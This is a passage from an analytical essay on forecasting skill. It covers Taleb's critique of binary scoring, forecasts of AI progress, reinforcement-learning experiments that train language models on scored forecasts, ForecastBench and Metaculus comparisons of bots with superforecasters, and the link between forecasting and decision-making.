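*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) divides a forecaster's score into parts, including a penalty for having the wrong probability and a part called exposure, which depends on how the event turns out. When the correct probability is 3%, saying 1% adds an average penalty of only 0.0004 per question, while luck in the outcome typically moves the score by about 0.17. Two forecasters who answer the same questions share most of this luck, but the luck that remains in the difference between their scores is still about 17 times the penalty.

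Logarithmic scoring helps a little. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for catastrophic risks because it severely penalizes forecasters who give a tiny probability to something that then happens. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In the example, this rule reduces the number of questions needed from about 790 to about 570. It also gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss disasters, but without the outcomes we still can't tell who was right.

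### Taleb's objection

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, objects that even a perfect record on yes-or-no questions would measure the wrong thing. Tetlock at first agreed with much of this. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes "binaries", which pay a fixed amount if an event happens, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss depends on the event's size. Most real exposures are vanilla, and they are much more sensitive to extreme events. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) complains that decision-making researchers far too often use one as a proxy for the other.

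Two forecasters can get the same score on a yes-or-no question and still disagree greatly about how bad the event would be. Suppose both give a 5% chance to a war that kills more than 100,000 people. Both also think that the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls as a power of the toll, but they disagree about the exponent. With an exponent of 2, wars above the threshold kill 200,000 people on average, while with an exponent of 1.1 they kill 1.1 million. A government that planned for the smaller war because its adviser had a good Brier score could be badly unprepared.

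Organisers could also ask about higher thresholds. The two forecasters would give a war that kills more than a million people probabilities of 0.05% and 0.4%. But telling those two probabilities apart reliably would take about 3,000 independent questions, so this answer to the objection about size runs into the problem of rarity.

By 2022 Taleb and his co-authors had called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade" that pretended to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that it never had that aim. Intelligence agencies had wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and Tetlock and colleagues compared dismissing such answers to dismissing someone who improves people's eyesight by 30% because those people still can't see predators miles away. But they conceded that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to "fall toward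 zero for increasingly rare events", though nobody had tested how rare events must be for that to happen.

They argue that the skill might still be useful by drawing on signal detection theory, which compares how often a forecaster flags events that happen with how often they flag events that don't. On their rough figures, a superforecaster who flags half of the events that happen will also flag 16% of those that don't, while an ordinary forecaster who flags the same half will flag 31%. On a set of questions where 30% of events happen, 57% of the events the superforecaster flags would happen. If the same ability carried over to events that happen only 1% of the time, that share would fall to about 3%, or one in 33, compared with one in 62 for the ordinary forecaster.

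A government that could respond to only a few warnings would prefer the superforecaster's list, even though nearly every item on it would be a false alarm. Tetlock and colleagues argue that Taleb needs such a list, because he accepts that some claims of catastrophe are frivolous, and separating those from the serious ones requires judging probabilities. They ask what a prudent president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

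This is a good defence of trying to estimate rare risks, but Taleb's criticism still holds because it doesn't show that someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions can do so. For a decisive act, the size of the loss may be fixed in advance, so the probability of a yes-or-no outcome could be close to what the decision-maker needs. However, there would be no track record to support that probability.

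### Forecasts of AI progress

AI lets researchers test how well people forecast when the past is a poor guide, because it has changed quickly and forecasts about it can be checked in years instead of decades. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI over the long run. Both groups' views barely changed over four months of discussion, during which participants were rewarded for sharing their best arguments.

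Neither side can yet prove the other wrong about extinction, but the tournament also included short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

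| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' lead may not come from a better understanding of AI. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts' errors were larger. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the total was 0.01 million. People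 who expect rapid progress in their own field will seem more perceptive when the field speeds up than when it stalls.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters of both types failed to beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. They did far better than educated members of the public, so they still had some skill, but beating other people is less impressive when such simple rules do as well. Short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with people's views on existential risk, so the tournament can't yet help anyone choose between the pessimists and the optimists.

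By 2025 AI had visibly progressed faster than earlier forecasts, and the institute had started a larger panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, plus 60 superforecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Many of the new forecasts again underestimated the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compares several of them with the results. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, and had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. It reached that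 level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on growth or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right. The familiar expectation that economies change slowly was accurate, and the errors were concentrated in forecasts of what AI systems could do and how fast companies could sell them.

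The most striking miss concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one that year. In September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

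A forecast of 5% for an event that happens earns a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. But whether the event counts as having happened depends on the question's exact wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years, so a forecaster who doubted that this question would resolve in 2026 could have been right even if they had underestimated AI.

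AI forecasters were no better than people at predicting AI progress, although they had caught up on ordinary questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found no significant difference between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where techniques that work elsewhere seem to fail. He lists predicting AI progress among the open problems for AI forecasters, along with conditional and causal questions.

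### A failure of method or a run of bad luck

One explanation is that superforecasters' habits suit a world where little changes in a few months. Starting from past frequencies and expecting the status quo to last are good rules for elections, wars and treaties. In AI, rapid change was the status quo, so someone who treated each advance as an exception that needed special evidence would expect it too late. This would also explain why superforecasters did worse than the domain experts, who had less practice at predicting that little would change.

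Todd identifies two of his own mistakes that support this explanation. AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that, on the curve that test scores tend to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A test that AI mostly fails can therefore be much closer to being solved than it looks.

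But only the mistake about test scores was clearly an error of method. If two trends seem equally likely, a forecast halfway between them is reasonable, even though it will be wrong on every test whichever trend holds. Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem with AI forecasts. Good forecasters are sometimes wrong, and if one trend drives dozens of questions, a mistake about that trend will make them wrong on all of those questions together.

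How strongly the four benchmark results from the 2022 tournament favour the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same improvements in language models produced all four. If the outcomes were as strongly correlated as possible, the chance of all four would be that of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results would then favour the experts by less than 4 to 1, which is modest evidence.

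Correlation explains errors less well when they continue over several years. Forecasters who see their earlier misses can adjust, and Dawid's theorem implies that coherent forecasters should not expect to keep erring in the same direction. The forecasts from the 2022 tournament, the panel that began in 2025 and the summer of 2026 were all too slow. But these are only three rounds, and if each was equally likely to be too fast or too slow, all three would be too slow one time in eight. Alexander also chose the 5% forecast as an example because it had failed.

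Not all forecasts erred in the same direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated how fast AI would advance. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Forecasters who took trends into account could still overshoot, so rejecting the status quo did not make the right answer obvious.

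The superforecasters' errors look like more than bad luck, because they persisted after feedback and were larger than the experts' errors on the same questions. But the evidence comes from only a few rounds on one technology, so it does not show that their methods fail whenever the world changes. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute has also begun asking its panel the same questions again, as it explains in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, so researchers can see how people revise their views as results arrive.

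Forecasting skill seems partly specific to a subject. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people who best predicted AI's technical progress succeeded largely by taking trend lines seriously, and have a worse record on politics and culture. In Kokotajlo's early scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, most of the technical forecasts held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. These forecasters and the superforecasters had each learned rules that worked on the questions they knew best.

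Forecasters can relearn such rules. Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. But he had months of new test results to learn from, and someone making a one-shot decision in a changed world may have to act before any such results exist.

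## AI systems trained and tested on forecasting

An AI model can attempt more forecasting questions in a day than a tournament participant does in a year. Researchers can also test the effect of training by keeping a copy of the original model, training a second copy on scored forecasts, and giving both the same new questions. If the trained copy does better by more than chance can explain, the training caused the improvement. Human tournaments don't allow such a clean comparison, because veterans chose to come back and superforecasters had help from elite teammates.

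### Training on outcomes

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of outcome-based training in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. The model reads a question and news headlines from before a chosen date, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a probability, p, that the event will happen. Once the outcome is known, the training program calculates the reward, −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score with a minus sign, so the best reward is 0 and the worst is −1. The program then changes the model's parameters slightly to make text like the high-reward answers more likely and text like the low-reward answers less likely.

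A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each of a model's answers with its other answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question four times, with forecasts of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative squared error, the four rewards are −0.49, −0.25, −0.09 and −0.01, with an average of −0.21. The 70% and 90% answers score above the average by 0.12 and 0.20, so training makes the reasoning that led to them more likely and the reasoning behind the other two less likely.

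Training on a single event that happens makes a model overconfident, because a forecast of 90% gets a higher reward than one of 70%. Training on other events corrects this. If 70% of the events that the model can't tell apart happen, answering 90% to all of them gets an average reward of −0.25, while answering 70% gets −0.21. The model learns to answer 70% only because it is trained on many different events, so this kind of training directly tests selection through one-shot trials. Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in chronological order, because the model overfitted badly when they repeated questions after training it on the outcomes.

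The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 software-generated questions. The test consisted of 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies after sorting the forecasts into ten equal groups.

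| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax, a related method, compares each reward with a learned baseline instead of the group's average. Part of its small lead may come from combining seven forecasts, since averaging reduces noise. Training closed about two fifths of the gap with the market, from 0.064 for the original model to 0.039 for the ReMax version.

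Better calibration probably explains only a small part of the gain. If the calibration gaps were about equal in all ten groups, the calibration term in Murphy's split of the Brier score would have fallen by 0.005, from 0.008 to 0.003, for the model trained with modified GRPO. Its total score improved by 0.023, so most of the improvement would have to come from better discrimination.

The training and test questions came from the same market and had the same yes-or-no format. The experiment therefore shows that the skill carried over to new events, but it didn't test whether it would carry over to new kinds of question.

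### Why training can push forecasts to 0% or 100%

The standard version of GRPO also divides the difference between each answer's reward and the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps the updates similar in size but distorts what the model learns.

Suppose a model sometimes answers 80% and sometimes 100% on events that happen 80% of the time. Answering 100% gets a reward 0.04 higher than answering 80% when an event happens, and 0.36 lower when it doesn't. Over five events, four of which happen, answering 100% gains 0.16 and loses 0.36, so the reward correctly favours 80%. But dividing by the standard deviation makes every gain and loss the same size. Answering 100% then does better four times out of five, so training pushes the model towards certainty, much as competing for first place may have pushed the superforecasters.

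*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out the probability that such training aims for. The training in effect divides the true probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, if the model gives its two answers equally often, the standard deviation is 0.02 when the event happens and 0.18 when it does not, so the target becomes about 97% instead of 80%.

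When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. The model's output described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or ended in gibberish. The researchers then added penalties for such text and trained on the larger set of questions. Gibberish became rarer, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

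Ye and colleagues ran the cleanest test, training pairs of models that differed only in whether the program divided by the standard deviation. With the division, Brier and logarithmic scores got steadily worse during training, but the share of questions on which the answer the model rated most likely was correct hardly changed. Murphy's split showed that most of the damage was to calibration, which is easier to repair than discrimination. Left unrepaired, the damage matters most for rare events, where a few percentage points can change a decision.

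### Keeping the answers out of the test

Turtel and colleagues tested their model on events that had already happened. Researchers usually do this because waiting for new events is slow, but a model can then look skilled because it has seen the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between answers in the model's original training text and answers in material it receives during the test.

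Setting a date limit on a web search does not reliably keep out later information. News sites update old articles, and a search engine's ranking can reflect what happened later. Turtel and colleagues used another model, OpenAI's o3, to look for headlines that revealed later events, and dropped the affected questions.

They also found that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose that in June someone collects resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before December?" These can have resolved by June only if the event has already happened, so every answer is yes. To avoid this, the researchers kept only test questions whose original closing dates had passed when they assembled the data.

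Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, also found leaked answers in their training data. They trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, on questions that other models had written from about 248,000 news articles. A typical question was who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. More than 40% of the questions that passed the early quality checks contained the answer in their wording. A model trained on the raw questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for these giveaways. After rewriting and filtering, about 52,000 of the 745,000 questions remained.

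OpenForecaster used a frozen archive of news, limited to articles published at least a month before each question resolved. The researchers tested it on events from May to August 2025, after the release of its base model, so the base model could not have memorised the outcomes.

Training on events that are still in the future removes both routes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this every day. It gathers about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 of them, balanced across subjects. At 8 p.m., a model searches the web and forecasts what will happen by the next day. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, computes the same reward, −(p − y)², and updates the model. It discards questions whose outcomes it can't find, about 36% in a five-day sample.

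### Questions of a kind absent from training

Han and colleagues trained three small models, with roughly 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for eight days. Outcomes became available at a rate that would have given each model about 2,600 events to learn from. The researchers saved a copy of each model after each day, then tested all the copies and the original models on the same 500 questions on the same date. With more training, accuracy generally rose, Brier scores and calibration error generally fell, and the models improved on most subjects.

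Training had used only yes-or-no questions, so the researchers also tested the models for five days on up to 50 questions a day in four formats. The formats included choosing among as many as 26 options and predicting a number, such as the price of hogs. All three models scored higher overall than before training, and in some cases beat GPT-5.4 with web search, a far more capable general model.

This is good evidence that the skill was not tied to one answer format, but the questions still closely resembled the training questions. One training question asked whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April would be 84 or 85°F. Most such questions have many precedents, and all of them resolved within about a day. The models could also look up prediction markets, so they may have learned to find and rely on other people's forecasts.

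Chandak and colleagues found less transfer between formats. They argue that yes-or-no questions are a noisy way to train because even bad reasoning reaches the right answer about half the time. They therefore used open-ended questions, to which the model replies with one answer and the probability q that it is right. A right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². Higher scores are better, and an answer given with zero probability scores 0.

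When this score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, because a correct guess made with low confidence scored almost nothing. Adding a bonus of 1 for each right answer reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

Researchers compared question formats by training three copies of one model on 20,000 questions each. They then tested the copies on open-ended questions from The Guardian, on which the original model scored −0.009. The copy trained on open-ended questions scored 0.086, the copy trained on a mixture of both formats scored 0.065, and the copy trained only on yes-or-no questions scored 0.004. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the copy trained only on open-ended questions did not improve, but the other two did.

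These copies had learned from much the same news, but each improved mainly on the kind of question it was trained on. The final OpenForecaster trained on both kinds. On 302 open-ended questions from five news outlets that it had not trained on, it had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 15 times as many parameters. Like the other models tested, it did gradually worse from month to month as the events moved further from its training data.

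Some of the improvement carried over to tasks other than forecasting. The model also became better calibrated on factual quizzes and graduate-level science questions, though it had not been trained on them. Unlike in the superforecasters' laboratory tests, training on forecasts clearly caused the gain.

The model's forecasts for events up to 2028 did not become consistently more coherent. Contradictions that would let someone place bets with a sure profit fell by 15% according to the paper's detailed results, although the main text gives 44%. The fall came mostly from questions about combined events. Contradictions between the probability of an event and the probability of its opposite rose by 46%, so a model can evidently earn better scores while breaking one of the simplest rules of probability more often.

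Ye and colleagues later applied the OpenForecaster training recipe to a larger model and got mixed results. The model's Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on one set of events from spring 2026 and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another. These scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, and many of the questions had more than two possible answers. The recipe trains a model on articles selected for it, but in the new test the model had to find its own. After training, it used its search and reading tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4.

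Their own system, AlphaBet, learns both to search and to forecast. In training, it forecasts each event on several dates before the outcome, so each event provides several training examples. After training on 1,028 Polymarket events, it scored 0.626 and 0.528 on the same two tests. A version trained to forecast each event on only one date scored 0.668 and 0.540. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

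To find out what AlphaBet had learned, the researchers swapped the articles it had found with those the original model had found. Models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with AlphaBet's articles than with the original's. When both read the same articles, AlphaBet scored about 0.06 better than the original. So it had become a little better at finding evidence and much better at turning evidence into probabilities. It still did worse than the crowd of traders whose market supplied the questions.

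None of the four experiments left a whole subject, such as epidemics, out of training and then tested the model on it. That would test much more directly whether the skill extends to unfamiliar kinds of event. It would also be easier to do with models than with people, who might have learned about the missing subject through their careers or hobbies, although a model could still have learned about it from its original training text.

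### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The most ambitious claims about AI forecasting come from live contests such as ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters on "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and conflict statistics, and "market questions", which come from Polymarket, Metaculus and similar sites. Entrants may use any method, including web search, special training and combinations of several models.

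In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgment about novel, one-off events. Dataset questions favour machines, which can look up large amounts of data and work out base rates quickly.

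"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the test could not rule out equal accuracy. For the four systems the institute lists, the p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, so chance could easily produce differences of that size. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024. The company has a commercial stake in the comparison, but its complaint is fair. The superforecasters worked largely alone, without the benefits of teamwork, and hardly updated their forecasts. The AI systems, meanwhile, have kept improving.

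The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reports that 39 superforecasters made one forecast per question on a single day, and that 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI entries have answered up to about 3,000 other market questions. ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score on each question so that neither group gains from easier questions. By this measure, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 and Cassi beat it by 0.022. The uncertainty in each figure is several times larger than the difference between them.

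ForecastBench has tested so many systems that some would do well by luck. Dominus counted 527 entries, including the superforecasters, with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did clearly worse than the market price, and none did clearly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi need no correction because other people had already named them. That is true of the superforecasters, but the institute named Cassi because it was already at the top of the table, and luck could have helped put it there. If the 85 or so entries that did not clearly lose to the market were all exactly as good as the market, and their results were independent, there would be a nearly 30% chance that at least one would look as good as Cassi did.

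Another objection is that the benchmark supplies the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Copying the price would score about 71 on ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Dominus reports that the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than if they had copied it. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher than copying the price would have.

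Superforecasters saw the same prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right." They scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6. The comparison is fair in this respect, but it measures how much each could add to a crowd's forecast. Someone facing a one-shot decision, particularly a secret one, would seldom have a market price to start from. The baseline models' score of 51.5 suggests that AI systems may forecast less well in that situation, though those models could not search for evidence as Cassi can.

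Good Judgment also disputes how novel the market questions are. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data.

The institute announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. For now, ForecastBench shows that the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters working alone did in 2024, but not that they are better than the best teams today.

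### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs contests that compare AI bots with current human forecasts instead of an old baseline. Since 2024, a team of its professional forecasters has answered the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, the questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March.

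The main comparison is between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. In the table, a score of 0 means that the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Metaculus, those for the spring come from Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and those for the summer come from Wilson's later report.

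| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0, from the p-value of 0.935 |

For the first year the bots made no clear progress against the professionals. Then, between mid-2025 and spring 2026, nearly the whole gap disappeared. The confidence intervals for those two seasons are far apart, so this change is unlikely to be luck. The change from spring to summer is too small to mean anything.

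Two teams can forecast differently and still produce a score close to zero. In spring 2026, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. According to Metaculus, the bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the comparison included only 21 numerical questions.

Individual professionals have kept more of their lead. In spring, nine of the ten did better than every individual bot, and Wilson found that four still did in summer. Bots score better in teams because combining their forecasts removes some of their errors. In spring, the best individual bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

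AI systems have also placed near the top in open competitions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, as Astral Codex Ten reported. On 20 August, with the summer cup still under way, bots were first, fourth and fifth. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) cites this to explain why he has dropped his view of a year earlier that language models can't compete with the best human forecasters. He works with Preseen, but Metaculus's own results support his change of mind.

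These results also bear on a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI would not meaningfully beat trained humans at geopolitical forecasting. They are right so far, since no contest has shown a clear AI lead over a current team of professionals. But their prediction allows AI at most a tie, and it looks much less safe than it did in mid-2025 because the bots' score has risen from −20.03 to −0.26.

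A small AI lead would be hard to detect with these contests. At the precision of the spring and summer results, the bots would have to win by about four to six points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Geopolitics is also only one of many topics on Metaculus, so a proper test of the prediction would need many more geopolitical questions. The prediction could still prove correct if the professionals are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, because better AI would then have little room to pull ahead.

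### How far this supports premise 4

Premise 4 requires selection to build forecasting skill, not AI to forecast better than people. The training experiments are the best evidence that selection can do this. After training on between about a thousand and a hundred thousand events, models were better at forecasting events that had not appeared in training. They must have learned rules that hold across events, since memorised outcomes would not have helped. These experiments are stronger evidence than the human tournaments because they show that scored trials can create skill as well as reveal it.

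The contests provide less evidence about where the skill came from. Cassi combines several models, checks their reasoning and searches for recent news, and the institute's description does not include how much training on outcomes contributed. In the instructions for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. General-purpose models have also been trained on a great deal of human writing about politics, probability and forecasting, so part of their knowledge comes from people's experience.

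Still, the contests do select among finished systems, much as the Good Judgment Project selected people. Metaculus picks its ten bots by their scores on questions that the professionals do not answer, then tests them on different questions. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the selected ten scored −0.26. Systems selected for their record on one set of unique events therefore did far better than the rest on another set.

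Selection over many unique events builds forecasting skill in AI systems, but so far only on the kinds of events that tournaments and prediction markets ask about. Most of the questions used to select these systems resolve within days or months and concern events that the news covers, and they often come with a market price or a useful precedent. AI forecasters were no better than people at predicting AI progress, where precedents misled both.

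## From predicting to acting in people and AI systems

Premise 3, that skill at predicting carries over to acting, is partly true almost by definition, because every decision depends on some forecast. It is less clear how much of acting well consists of forecasting well.

### What acting adds

People who act have to work out for themselves which questions to ask, whereas forecasters in a tournament get theirs from the organisers. A government that asks only whether an invasion will succeed may never consider a blockade, a smaller operation or waiting a year. Once it has settled on a plan, it has to notice when something goes wrong and adjust in time, often against an opponent who is also adjusting.

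People who act can also change the probability that a forecaster only tries to estimate. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, cites the writer Carissa Véliz's point that the only way to be certain where somebody will be tomorrow is to force them to be there. Harford adds that the process of forecasting can be valuable apart from the number it produces, because a good planning exercise gets experts and decision-makers to think through possible futures together. A leader who gets "30%" from a machine in five minutes learns that the plan is risky but misses a discussion that might have produced a better one.

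### When a good forecast is enough

Suppose an action gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. If the probability of success is p, the expected result of acting is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when

p > L/(G + L).

If success gains 1 and failure loses 4, a plan is worth trying only when its chance of success is above 4/5, or 80%. Trying a plan with a 30% chance would lose 2.5 on average. A well-calibrated agent holds back, so on average it ends up 2.5 better off than an overconfident agent that tries the same plan, but it gains nothing. To come out ahead, it needs a better plan, such as one with a 90% chance, which would gain 0.5 on average. Calibration does not produce that plan, and discrimination can pick it out from weaker ones only if somebody has thought of it.

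A forecasting error changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, the chance of success above which acting is the better choice. An agent that estimates a 60% chance of success for a plan whose true chance is 30% forecasts poorly but still makes the right decision. If it estimates 85% when the true chance is 75%, the error is smaller but the decision is wrong. The threshold also depends on what happens if nobody acts. If waiting would mean a loss of 2, the threshold is 40%.

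Being able to change course can matter more than the original forecast. A plan with a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 4 loses 1 on average. If the agent can tell halfway through that the plan is failing, and can withdraw with a loss of only 1, the same plan gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average and becomes worth trying. A tournament rewards forecasters for noticing signs of failure early, but it does not test whether they could have organised the withdrawal.

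Choosing among options also makes forecasting errors more dangerous. Suppose a planner considers twenty plans that each have a 50% chance of success, and the planner's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the plan that looks best will seem to have about a 69% chance. A planner who picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one they have overestimated, whereas tournament organisers don't choose questions based on a forecaster's errors. Training and teamwork reduced random errors in the Good Judgment Project, and that reduction should therefore also help people who act on their forecasts.

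### People who found more than one company

The record of company founders is probably the closest human example of selection through different one-off ventures. Founders choose what business to start, when to start it and whom to work with, then spend years adjusting their plans. Some later start another company.

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,753 founders of companies backed by venture capital firms. It counted a company as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. Of these founders, 708 had started more than one company. Founders who had succeeded with one company had a 30% chance of succeeding with the next, compared with 22% for founders who had failed and 21% for first-time founders. These figures are adjusted for industry, year, location, stage of development and the investors' experience.

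Past success therefore helped founders, but experience without success hardly did. Similarly, the Good Judgment Project found that returning forecasters were no more accurate than newcomers. Founders may still learn from failure, since those who failed may have been less able to begin with and caught up through experience.

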